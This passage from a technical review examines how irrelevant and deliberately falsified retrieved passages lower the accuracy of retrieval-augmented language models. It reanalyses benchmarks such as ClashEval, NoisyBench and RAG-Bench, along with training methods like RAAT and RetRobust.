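The heads responsible varied by question. Niu and colleagues found between 30 and 110 of them depending on the relation, such as a country's currency or a company's headquarters. Earlier work had divided heads into "memory heads", which promote what the model learned in training, and "context heads", which promote what the prompt contains. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Switching off one head is therefore unlikely to make a model resist false passages in general. If the same head helps the model use golden passages, switching it off could also make the model worse at copying correct answers.

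### Added error or lost evidence?

Some of the damage attributed to false passages may come from the loss of true ones. Entity substitution adds evidence for a wrong answer, but it also removes evidence for the right one unless the prompt contains another golden passage.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, measured how much accuracy falls when a model loses evidence. They gave Qwen3 8B the top five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions, then removed or replaced one passage that the model had reported using, choosing one that supported the answer where possible. Accuracy, scored more leniently than exact match, fell from 58.5% to 28.5% when they removed the passage and to 27.0% when they replaced it with a related passage that didn't support the answer. For GPT-5.2, on 100 questions, accuracy was 69% with all the evidence, 48% after removal and 49% after replacement. Nearly all of the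 drop came from losing the evidence rather than from adding an irrelevant passage.

An experiment that falsifies the only golden passage could therefore record a loss of 20 or 30 points even if the reader ignored the false statement. HotpotQA questions usually need two facts, so the loss would probably be smaller for questions that need one fact and have several golden passages. Jain and Vedam's replacement passages were irrelevant, so their results don't show how much further a false one would lower accuracy.

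The table shows which designs avoid the problem.

| Design | What happens to the golden evidence | Does the loss include lost evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, RAG-Bench | One golden passage stays, and a second one is altered | No |
| Kim and colleagues, ACoRN | One golden passage stays, and another is altered | No |
| Wu and colleagues, NoiserBench | Golden passage stays, and false ones are added | No |
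| Liu and colleagues | Golden passage stays, and false ones are added | No |
| Park and Lee | Search results stay, and a false passage is added | No |
| Tu and colleagues | False passages replace search results | Yes, but random replacements lose evidence too |
| Longpre and colleagues; Yu and colleagues, conflict tests | The supporting passage is altered, with no true copy | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues, single passage; Luo and colleagues | The prompt has only a false or opposing passage | Yes |
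| Tang and colleagues | Random passages alone, or an altered passage alone | Yes, and the questions differ |

In all of the first five designs, erroneous passages did more damage than irrelevant ones even though the reader could still have found the right answer in the prompt, so lost evidence can't explain the difference. Erroneous passages also did more damage in Tu and colleagues' test at a 40% chance of replacement, where the random replacements control for the lost evidence.

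The designs that keep the golden passage still don't control for how closely the other passage matches the question. On RAG-Bench and ACoRN, only the erroneous passage began as a golden one, so it may match the question more closely than the distracting passage does. A cleaner test would make two versions of the spare golden passage, one with the answer deleted and one with it replaced by a wrong name. Any difference in accuracy between them would then come from the wrong name.

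## How does the damage grow with the amount of noise and the size of the error?

Accuracy usually falls steadily as erroneous passages make up more of the prompt, and the experiments don't show that even a small amount is safe. Among irrelevant passages, the first distracting one causes most of the loss in accuracy, while random ones do little harm until they push out the passages that contain the answer. Large falsehoods do less harm than small ones because models are more likely to repeat a false claim that is close to the truth.

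"More noise" can mean more noise passages, a higher noise share, or false claims that are further from the truth. A prompt with one erroneous passage out of two has the same noise share as a prompt with ten out of twenty, but the longer prompt can repeat the false claim ten times.

### What a "noise ratio" measures

In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) start with the top five search results and add random passages until the random ones make up about 30%, 50% or 70% of the final set. They call this noise share the "noise ratio".

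Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteDRAG*, a study of question answering over long documents with tables and figures, use the same term for a different quantity. If a system normally retrieves *K* passages, they append *rK* random ones, rounded down, and call *r* the noise ratio. The noise share *s* is then

$$s = \frac{rK}{K + rK} = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

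A ratio of 0.5 makes noise half of the prompt in one paper and a third of it in the other. The highest setting Chen and colleagues tested, 0.5, is close to the lowest that Dong and colleagues tested.

Both definitions count only the noise that the researchers added, but search results already contain passages without the answer. If a fraction *n* of the original results lacks the answer, the real noise share is (*n* + *r*)/(1 + *r*). The table shows how much the figures differ for a system that retrieves ten passages.

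| Random passages added to ten | Ratio to the original results | Share of the final set | Real noise share if half of the original ten lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 55% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 50% | 75% |
| 23 | 2.3 | 70% | 85% |

Rounding down causes a further problem when systems retrieve different numbers of passages. One system in *RouteDRAG* retrieves three pages, so it would get no noise at ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and one noise page at 0.5. A system that retrieves 20 passages would get ten noise passages at 0.5.

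In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) add distracting documents to the collection that the system searches. They measure this noise as the number of distracting documents per evidence document, so a setting of 1 means equal numbers of each. How many of the distracting documents reach the prompt depends on the retriever, so the setting can't be converted into the share of the prompt that is noise.

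### Adding irrelevant passages

Tests of this kind go back at least to RGB, which Jiawei Chen and colleagues released in 2023. It scores robustness to irrelevant passages separately from robustness to false ones. In the 2026 tests, random text mostly caused small losses. At a ratio of 0.5, where random text made up a third of the prompt, Chen and colleagues' system lost about 2 points on one set of documents and 1.5 on another. A competing system lost about 2 and 6 points on the same sets.

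Dong and colleagues report only marginal losses even when 70% of the passages are random. Their system uses a language model to label each passage as supportive, contextual or irrelevant before it answers. The result is therefore evidence that this filter works on random passages, but it provides little evidence about how a reader performs on unfiltered passages.

Quek and colleagues found that adding as many distracting documents as evidence documents lowered the accuracy of two retrieval systems by 4.8 to 6.2 points. They tested each system only with and without these added distractors, so it is unclear from their results whether the loss would level off or keep growing as more were added.

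The first distracting passage placed directly in the prompt seems to do most of the damage. In the Llama 2 results that started the dispute over random passages, one distracting passage caused almost three-quarters of the loss that 18 caused when the golden passage stayed next to the question. The share of distracting passages was already 50% with one and rose only to 95% with 18.

Replacing search results with random passages can have something like a threshold effect. When Tu and colleagues raised the chance of replacing each result from 40% to 100%, a two-and-a-half-fold increase, Llama 3.2 3B's loss from random passages grew nearly sevenfold. This is probably because one surviving golden passage is often enough. For a question with two golden passages, a 40% chance removes both only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The loss from erroneous replacements roughly tripled, which is closer to proportional,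 presumably because a false passage can do harm while a golden one is still there.

### Adding erroneous passages

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) corrupted a growing number of the top five retrieved passages. In some runs they substituted entities, and in others GPT-4 rewrote the passages to give a different answer. They tested a version of GPT-3.5 and FiD, a reader built on T5 that processes each passage separately before combining them. The table shows exact match.

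| Reader | False passages | Questions | No retrieval | 0% false | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | Swapped answer | Natural Questions, 1,830 | 14.7 | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Swapped answer | Natural Questions, 1,830 | 36.8 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Swapped answer | Natural Questions, 256 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 40.2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-4 | Natural Questions, 256 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
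| GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-4 | TriviaQA, 256 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 43.0 |

The percentages understate how many of the passages containing the answer were false. They are shares of all five passages per question, but only passages containing the answer could be corrupted, and only about half contained it. In the 1,830-question test, the 35% column covers a setting in which 3,471 of roughly 4,640 such passages, or three-quarters, were false. The 15% and 25% columns correspond to about 30% and 50% of these passages. Even if all of them had been false, the reported percentage would have been only 51%.

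On the larger test, FiD loses 15.6 points at the first dose, 7.7 more at the second and 9.4 more at the third. GPT-3.5 loses 8.2, then 7.2, then 13.6. FiD's largest loss comes at the first dose and GPT-3.5's at the third, but neither model's accuracy holds steady and then drops suddenly.

The useful threshold is the point where retrieval stops helping. With swapped answers, GPT-3.5 falls to its no-retrieval baseline when about half of the answer-bearing passages are false. With false passages written by GPT-4, it falls below the baseline on both question sets even at the smallest amount tested. On TriviaQA this is partly because retrieval had added only 7.8 points before any false passages were introduced. FiD stays above its baseline throughout, but that baseline is very low.

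At the lowest noise level, GPT-4's passages lowered GPT-3.5's score by 21.9 points, compared with 10.2 for swapped answers. At the highest level, the gap had narrowed to 6.7 points, and FiD scored about the same with both kinds (28.5% and 28.1%). With 256 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

Hong and colleagues conclude that readers are brittle even when the golden passages are provided. This is true at low corruption rates but less so at high ones, because they altered golden passages instead of adding false ones. For a question with two golden passages, a 75% chance of corrupting each leaves neither intact 56% of the time. The steep curves therefore reflect both the false answers misleading the reader and the loss of the true ones.

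### From zero to three false passages

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, used only questions that a reader could answer without any passages. They came from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. Each prompt contained three passages, of which zero to three were false. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false ones, under instructions to differ from the truth in a subtle but meaningful way. The table shows how often a reader abandoned its correct answer, with the number of questions in brackets.

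| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% (28) | 41.7% (20) |
| 1 | 41.9% (31) | 47.9% (23) |
| 2 | 45.9% (34) | 58.3% (28) |
| 3 | 56.8% (42) | 56.3% (27) |

GPT-4o knew the answers to 74 of the 100 sampled questions. Yigit-Sert reports 49 for Llama, although the paper's percentages fit 48. Yigit-Sert describes a sharp break for Llama at two false passages, but the break is a difference of five questions, and the rate falls by one question when the third passage is also false. A statistical test found that the four conditions differed overall, but it doesn't show where along the curve the change happens.

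The abandonment rate with no false passages is the bigger problem. The "clean" passages used there came from a BM25 search of Wikipedia for the question and its correct answer, and were cut to three or four sentences. Yigit-Sert expected them to support the answer but doesn't report checking. They are unlikely to do so for some questions, such as whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight. The condition with no false passages is therefore probably closer to a mixture of golden and distracting passages than to a golden-only baseline.

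In Yigit-Sert's confidence grading, a wrong answer scores 0 if its wording is hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.607 higher on average with three false passages than with none. Because the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most 0.39, so at least 17 of those 28 were hedged. By the same arithmetic, at least 34 of the 42 wrong answers with three false passages were not hedged. Out of 74 known questions, the number that GPT-4o answered wrongly without hedging therefore rose from at most 11 to at least 34. This is a much larger change than the rise in all wrong answers from 38% to 57%, though it depends on hand grading and a small sample.

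### Repetition and order

The number of false passages may matter less than how many different arguments they contain. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question has about nine web passages, some supporting "yes" and some "no". GroupQA measures how often passages change a model's answer, not whether the answer is right.

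For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten passages that all opposed the answer the model had given on its own. The passages either came from different sources or paraphrased a single source. The table also gives the average number of passages it took to change an answer, counting only the answers that changed.

| Model | Answers changed, different sources | Answers changed, paraphrases | Passages needed, different sources | Passages needed, paraphrases |
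|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

When Llama changed an answer, it did so after an average of 1.27 opposing passages, so at least 73% of these changes came with the first passage. The share of changed answers therefore rises steeply and then levels off. About a third of the answers did not change even after every opposing passage from different sources. Paraphrases took longer to change an answer but changed more answers in the end.

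Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for agreement between sources. The figures fit that conclusion, but the different sources were often poor. Three-quarters of GroupQA's passages are labelled "weak", and one passage counted as evidence against the diamond industry's economic benefits is a bibliography entry. Additional passages of that quality would add little to the first.

Repetition changed models' answers much less often when the prompt started with one passage on each side. This setup is closer to a prompt containing both a golden and an erroneous passage. With this setup, passages from different sources became more persuasive than paraphrases for Llama 3.1 70B, but paraphrases sometimes remained more persuasive for smaller models.

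Passage order had a small effect, with Llama 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the passage supporting that answer came first. The effect was much larger and in the other direction in the Llama 2 experiments, where the golden passage helped most when it came last, but those prompts contained up to 19 passages, compared with only two here.

### How far the false claim lies from the truth

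In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and gave each model one passage with an altered answer. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifted years by up to a century. They altered names in three grades, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", the fictitious "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the absurd "Blob Lawnface".

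Models followed the passage less often the further its false value was from the truth. In one of the paper's examples, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. The model repeated the passage's figure when it was 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when it was 3, 12 or 300 mg. It also accepted Sevastopol as a birthplace when the correct answer was Simferopol, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis".

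Wu, Wu and Zou fitted straight lines to these results, which show the overall trend but can't reveal a point at which a claim suddenly becomes unbelievable. The olanzapine example suggests that the size of the error alone doesn't determine whether the model accepts a claim, since it accepted a dose 15 mg too high and rejected one 18 mg too low.

A model is also less likely to follow a passage when it is more confident in its own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer the model gave without a passage. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage, depending on the question type and model. High confidence is therefore weak protection against wrong passages on some kinds of question.

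Averaged over all sizes of error, models that knew the right answer still gave the passage's false answer from 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. The paper's headline figure of over 60% applies only to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. An appendix table lists GPT-4o's "context bias" as 30.4%, half of the 60.8% reported in the main results. The appendix apparently also counts cases where the passage was right and the model wrong, so the two figures are not comparable.

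A model that rejects a false value can still answer wrongly. GPT-4o's 20 mg was also wrong, although it had answered correctly when the passage gave the true dose. GPT-4o answered 94.1% of the questions correctly with a true passage and 46.7% with none, so its accuracy would have dropped by about 47 points even if it had rejected every false value and fallen back on its own knowledge. It kept its own correct answer only 32.7% of the time, which implies an accuracy of roughly 15% with altered passages. In this design, losing the only golden passage accounts for more of the damage than the false value does, and the size of the error can influence only the remaining 30 points or so.

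Wu, Wu and Zou also changed the share of noise by adding four related passages to the single false one. GPT-4o then gave the false answer in 38.3% of the cases where it knew the right one, down from 58.2%. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. Some of the added passages may have contained the right answer, which would explain part of the improvement.

Adding the same four passages also lowered accuracy when the main passage was correct, from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus and from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o. The extra context therefore protected GPT-4o from a false passage with little loss of accuracy on correct ones, while Claude Opus lost nearly ten points for a small gain in protection.

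Exact match and similar metrics treat 45 mg and 300 mg as equally wrong. The downward trend therefore measures how often an error of a given size misleads the reader, not how much harm the wrong answer would do to someone who acted on it.

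## Do stronger models or training on noise remove the damage?

Stronger models are better at ignoring passages that are plainly off topic, but several reasoning models from 2025 still lost about 30 points or more of accuracy when given text that resembled the question. Researchers have tested fewer recent models on factually wrong passages, and no published test appears to compare the effects of irrelevant and wrong passages on the frontier models of late 2026. Training a model on noisy prompts can remove almost all of the loss, but the best result comes from a test whose prompts were built the same way as the training data.

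### Reasoning models and text that resembles the question

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it a chance to identify useless passages. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven such models on NoisyBench, a collection of 11 datasets. Three of the datasets (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue) involve answering questions with retrieved documents. The researchers tested each question with no added text, with a random document, and with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote after seeing the question. They filtered out passages that helped with the answer.

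The table gives simple averages over the three datasets. The scores use pass@k, which is probably more lenient than exact match because it usually counts a question as solved if any of several attempts is right.

| Model | Accuracy with no added text (%) | Points lost, random document | Points lost, hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 1.9 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
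| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.1 | 16.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.2 | 7.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 64.8 | 6.7 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 56.3 | 6.9 | 37.9 |

High accuracy without noise did not guarantee robustness: Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the highest accuracy but lost as much to hard negatives as Qwen3 30B did. The losses also varied greatly between datasets. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG but only from 65.6% to 64.0% on SealQA. Hard negatives usually did more damage than random documents, but on MultihopRAG DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points to a random document and fewer than 7 to a hard negative.

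Lee and colleagues define a hard negative by how closely it resembles the question, not by whether it states a wrong answer. Their hard negatives may therefore include both distracting and factually wrong passages, so the losses can't be attributed to either kind.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is weak evidence about question answering. It comes from the distilled Llama 8B model's harmonic mean over all 11 datasets, an average that one very low score can sharply lower. On a tool-use test for retail customer service, this model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that dataset, the drop in the average would be about 51%.

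Longer reasoning did not protect the models' accuracy. When Lee and colleagues sorted the added texts by similarity to the question, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as similarity rose. Longer distractors did not produce longer outputs, so the models apparently used the extra steps on text that looked relevant. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because a confusing passage could both lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer.

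In *PRGB Benchmark*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by giving the same Qwen3 models the same prompts with reasoning on and off. On English questions that required finding one fact in noisy passages, reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points for models from 8 to 235 billion parameters. The prompts always contained noise, so some of that gain might also appear on prompts without noise.

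PRGB grades noise by how closely its subject is related to the subject of the question. "Weak" noise concerns an unrelated group of entities, "moderate" noise concerns another entity in the same category as the one in the question, and "hard" noise concerns the broader category that entity belongs to. In one example, GPT-4o had to say when Mozart performed the Turkish March. The golden passage gave a date in 1786, and a noise passage gave a date in 1783 for a performance by Bobby McFerrin, an American singer born in 1950. GPT-4o answered with McFerrin's date.

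Larger models handled the closer passages better. Tan and colleagues replaced five weak noise passages with one weak, three moderate and one hard. This lowered accuracy on Chinese questions by 14.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 10.5 for the 32B model and 2.7 for the 72B model. On English questions, the losses were 4.3, 3.3 and 1.7 points. However, larger models sometimes paraphrased the source and dropped a required detail, such as the day from a full date, which the scoring counted as an error.

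PRGB can't show whether these models would reject an erroneous passage. Tan and colleagues insert arbitrary values into the golden passages so that models can't answer from memory, and a model must repeat those values to score. The benchmark therefore rewards models for relying on their passages, which also leads them to repeat errors when a passage is wrong.

### Newer models and false passages

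The clearest sign of progress on erroneous passages is on RGB's false-document questions. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 9% of those questions correctly and GPT-4o mini answered 71%. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have had only about 100 questions, but a 62-point gap is too large to be chance. GPT-4o mini had this advantage only when it could use its parametric knowledge. When the system relied on external knowledge alone, GPT-4o mini scored 0% and GPT-3.5 scored 3%.

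It is less clear that reasoning protects against false passages. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On Natural Questions and Bamboogle, false passages raised its average calibration error by about 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Most of this increase reflects lost accuracy, so the reasoning model seems to have lost at least as much accuracy as the ordinary one. Both models are small, and Liu and colleagues did not test larger ones such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

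Where the passages are placed also affects how a reasoning model uses them. Tang and colleagues propose Passage Injection, which puts the passages inside the model's reasoning instead of in the prompt, on the idea that a model trained to check its own reasoning may check the passages too. In one example, a passage wrongly located Northern Ireland in the United States. Qwen3 repeated the error when the passage was in the prompt and corrected it when the passage was in the reasoning.

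Tang and colleagues report that Passage Injection raises token F1 with both random and erroneous passages, and raises it more with erroneous ones, though the two tests used different questions. The results with ordinary search are easier to interpret because they include a control that moves only the instructions into the reasoning and leaves the passages in the prompt.

| Model | No retrieval | Passages in prompt | Instructions in reasoning | Passages in reasoning |
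|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 27.4 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.9 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 30.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

These are F1 scores averaged over four question sets, with five passages retrieved by BM25. For Qwen3 8B, moving the instructions accounts for about three-quarters of the gain. For Qwen3 32B, moving the instructions lowers the score slightly and moving the passages raises it by 2.9 points. The method also roughly halved the length of Qwen3 32B's output on the two question sets where Tang and colleagues measured it.

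Tests on more recent commercial models each leave out one kind of noise. Jain and Vedam ran GPT-5.2 with irrelevant replacement passages but no false ones. Their test also included a duplicated passage, which adds length but no noise, and accuracy fell only from 69% to 67%. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 false articles but no irrelevant passages for comparison.

Related evidence shows that strong models can differ greatly in how they handle false information. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions about recent news. They scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions. When the questions contained errors, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Another model tied with Grok 4 on the well-formed questions but scored 15 points lower on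 those with errors. The errors were in the questions, not in passages, and models may be less likely to contradict a user than a document. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with high accuracy on ordinary questions will resist false passages.

### Training on a mixture of passages

Instead of waiting for better models, developers can train the reader on noisy prompts. Yoran and colleagues introduced an early example of this, RetRobust, in 2023. For each training question, they gave Llama 2 13B the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability, and trained it to produce the correct answer regardless. For Natural Questions they used only 1,000 questions, and training took no more than a few hours. With good search results, the trained model did better than models trained without retrieval. With random passages it did about as well as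 those models, so it had learned to ignore the passages.

They also tried a filter that didn't require training the reader. A separate entailment model checked whether the passage supported the reader's answer, and if it didn't, the system used the answer the reader gave without retrieval. This stopped irrelevant passages from doing harm but also discarded useful ones. It would offer little protection against a factually wrong passage, because a passage that says Eero Saarinen designed the Sydney Opera House supports the answer "Eero Saarinen".

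RetRobust's training data contained no deliberately false passages. Fang and colleagues added them in Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT). For each question, they prepare four prompts: the golden passage alone, and the golden passage with a random, a distracting or an erroneous one. They compute the model's loss on each prompt, which is the average negative log-probability that it assigns to the tokens of the correct answer *y*:

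$$\mathcal{L}'(x', y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

Here *x′* is one of the four prompts and *θ* stands for the model's parameters. Ordinary training would average the four losses. RAAT instead takes the largest and adds a penalty for the spread between the largest and the smallest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}'_{\max} + 0.1\,(\mathcal{L}'_{\max} - \mathcal{L}'_{\min})^2$$

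Suppose the losses are 0.2 for the golden passage alone, 0.3 with a random passage, 0.5 with a distracting one and 0.9 with an erroneous one. The adaptive loss is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.949. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss. This is a min-max method because it minimises the model's loss on whichever prompt is currently the hardest. During training, that was usually the prompt with a distracting or an erroneous passage.

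RAAT also trains an added layer to identify which of the four prompts the model received. The full loss is twice the adaptive loss plus the classification loss.

For each kind of training, the table shows how many points of exact match Llama 2 7B loses on RAG-Bench relative to the golden-only baseline. A minus sign marks a gain.

| Training | Golden-only accuracy (%) | Random | Distracting | Erroneous |
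|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 8.9 | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| Golden passages only | 74.0 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Top two search results | 73.4 | −1.4 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| RetRobust mixture | 73.8 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| All four prompts, ordinary loss | 80.2 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With an erroneous passage in the prompt, the RAAT model scored 82.1%, compared with 38.4% for the untrained model. But the min-max loss contributed little to its robustness. Ordinary training on all four prompts reduced the drop in accuracy from noise just as much, and RAAT added another 1.5 to 3 points in every condition, including the one without noise. Removing the spread penalty slightly raised accuracy with an erroneous passage, to 82.8%, but lowered accuracy with a random passage from 82.7% to 79.9%.

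A loss of one point from erroneous passages is suspiciously small. If a golden and an erroneous passage were equally believable, a reader that didn't know the answer could only guess between them. Llama 2 7B can't know enough of the answers to explain such a small loss, so it must have learned to recognise something about the altered passages. Fang and colleagues made the false passages for training and testing in the same way. The model may have learned to spot leftover mentions of the true answer, names that don't fit the sentence, or a fixed order of passages if the researchers didn't shuffle them. Those cues would help much less with a well-written false web page. Testing the RAAT model on false passages written by a language model would show how much of its robustness carries over to more convincing text.

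### Smaller gains in later experiments

ACoRN trains only the summariser and leaves the reader unchanged. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a summary of the golden passages alone, then trained T5-large to produce the same summary from all five retrieved passages, including the noise. Under their 1/(*N*+1) rule, a question with *N* golden passages gets an erroneous passage with probability *N*/(*N*+1), which is 80% for four golden passages. The rule never alters more than one passage, so false passages never outnumber true ones in training. With three or more golden passages, the summariser can succeed by following the majority, which would fail if search returned several copies of the same false claim.

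Kim and colleagues trained a second summariser without noise to measure the benefit of training with it. The table shows exact match when the prompt contains one golden and one erroneous passage.

| Question set | Trained without added noise | Trained with added noise | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.7 | 49.1 | 20 of 1,417 |
| TriviaQA | 68.8 | 70.2 | 40 of 2,966 |
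| PopQA | 53.8 | 54.0 | 1 of 413 |

These gains are small, and on PopQA there is effectively none. The summariser trained with noise also scored higher on PopQA with only a golden passage (66.3% against 64.4%), so it lost more accuracy from an erroneous passage (12.3 points against 10.7). When two passages disagree, a model needs knowledge of the subject to tell which is true, and swapping names in training passages can't give it that knowledge for obscure subjects.

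Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts can make models perform worse. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three of the open models in their study on a training set they built of questions with distractors and hints. With hard negatives in the prompt, fine-tuning lowered eight of nine scores on the document-based datasets. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older abilities.

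Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy, worked better. Lee and colleagues' version, Rationale-Aware Reward, also rewards the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information in its reasoning. It raised the scores of Qwen3 4B by 3 to 4 points and those of Qwen3 30B by 4 to 5 points on the three datasets. For the distilled Llama 8B model, rewarding only the final answer gave higher scores than Rationale-Aware Reward on all three.

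The baselines in this experiment are a concern because the untrained Qwen3 30B scored 61.0% on MultihopRAG with hard negatives, but Qwen3 30B scored 28.0% under the same condition in the paper's main comparison. The two tables may use different versions of the model. The 33-point gap is several times larger than any gain that training produced for Qwen3 30B on these datasets.

### Does training matter less for newer models?

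Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, argue that elaborate training is becoming unnecessary. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with eight strategies, including RetRobust and RAAT, then tested them on the top five results from an ordinary search. On Natural Questions, they report that the best strategy's gain over the worst shrank from 21.87% with Llama 2 to 7.90% with Llama 3.

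Those figures are relative gains, not points of exact match. For Llama 3, the scores ranged from 41.13% to 44.38%, a difference of 3.25 points, which is 7.90% of the lower score. The Llama 2 figure doesn't follow from the scores in the paper. Both comparisons leave out the weakest strategy, training only on questions with a golden passage, but the equivalent Qwen figures include it. The table gives the recalculated spread in points.

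| Model | Spread including golden-only training | Spread excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The choice of strategy matters less for the newer model in each pair, but the change is smaller than the headline claim suggests. For Llama, the spread between strategies hardly shrinks when golden-only training is included. Much of the benefit of training may also have little to do with noise. Before training, Llama 2 scored 1.2% exact match on Natural Questions and Llama 3 scored 30.0%. Llama 2's near-zero score suggests that it rarely gave its answer in the short form that exact match requires.

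Ding and colleagues attribute the narrower spread partly to better calibration. On HotpotQA, untrained Llama 3 was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones (97.5% against 91.3%), while untrained Llama 2 was slightly more confident in its wrong ones. The comparison is shaky because exact match accepted only 3.3% of Llama 2's answers, and many of the rest may have been marked wrong only because they were too long.

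Their results are good evidence that newer models need less special training to cope with ordinary search results. On Llama 3, training with the top search result gave the best average over four question sets, 49.2%. Training with random passages from other questions gave 45.9%, and RAAT gave 44.3%. But these tests contained no planted falsehoods, so they were unlikely to show any benefit from teaching a model to resist them, and RAAT is the only one of the eight strategies whose original recipe includes erroneous passages.

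The finding may not extend to erroneous passages, which a model can't detect by careful reading alone. Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to the newer Llama model that Ding and colleagues tested. In the ACoRN tests, an erroneous passage still lowered its score by 4 to 11 points when the summariser had not been trained on added noise.

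## Do the results hold for passages that real search returns?

The results hold only in part. Ordinary search over Wikipedia helps models more often than it hurts them, but it still makes them miss some questions they would otherwise answer correctly. False pages written by people seriously reduce accuracy when they are the only passages in the prompt, but much less than the most persuasive falsehoods written by language models. No published study appears to have measured how often ordinary search results state a wrong answer, so the losses from planted errors can't yet be used to estimate the loss in a working system.

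### Ordinary results from Wikipedia

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, used only passages that search returned. They took 500 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, and searched a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia with BM25 and a dense retriever. Eleven models received between 5 and 100 passages in the retriever's order, in reverse or shuffled. Llama 3.3 70B scored each answer by whether it agreed with the reference, not by exact match.

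Write *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) for the correctness (1 or 0) of the answer to question *q* with *k* passages in order *o*, and *f*(*q*, 0) for its correctness without passages. Cao and colleagues define three measures:

- **No-degradation rate** is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it, *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, 0).
- **Retrieval size robustness** is the share of cases in which the answer with *k* passages is at least as good as with every smaller number tested.
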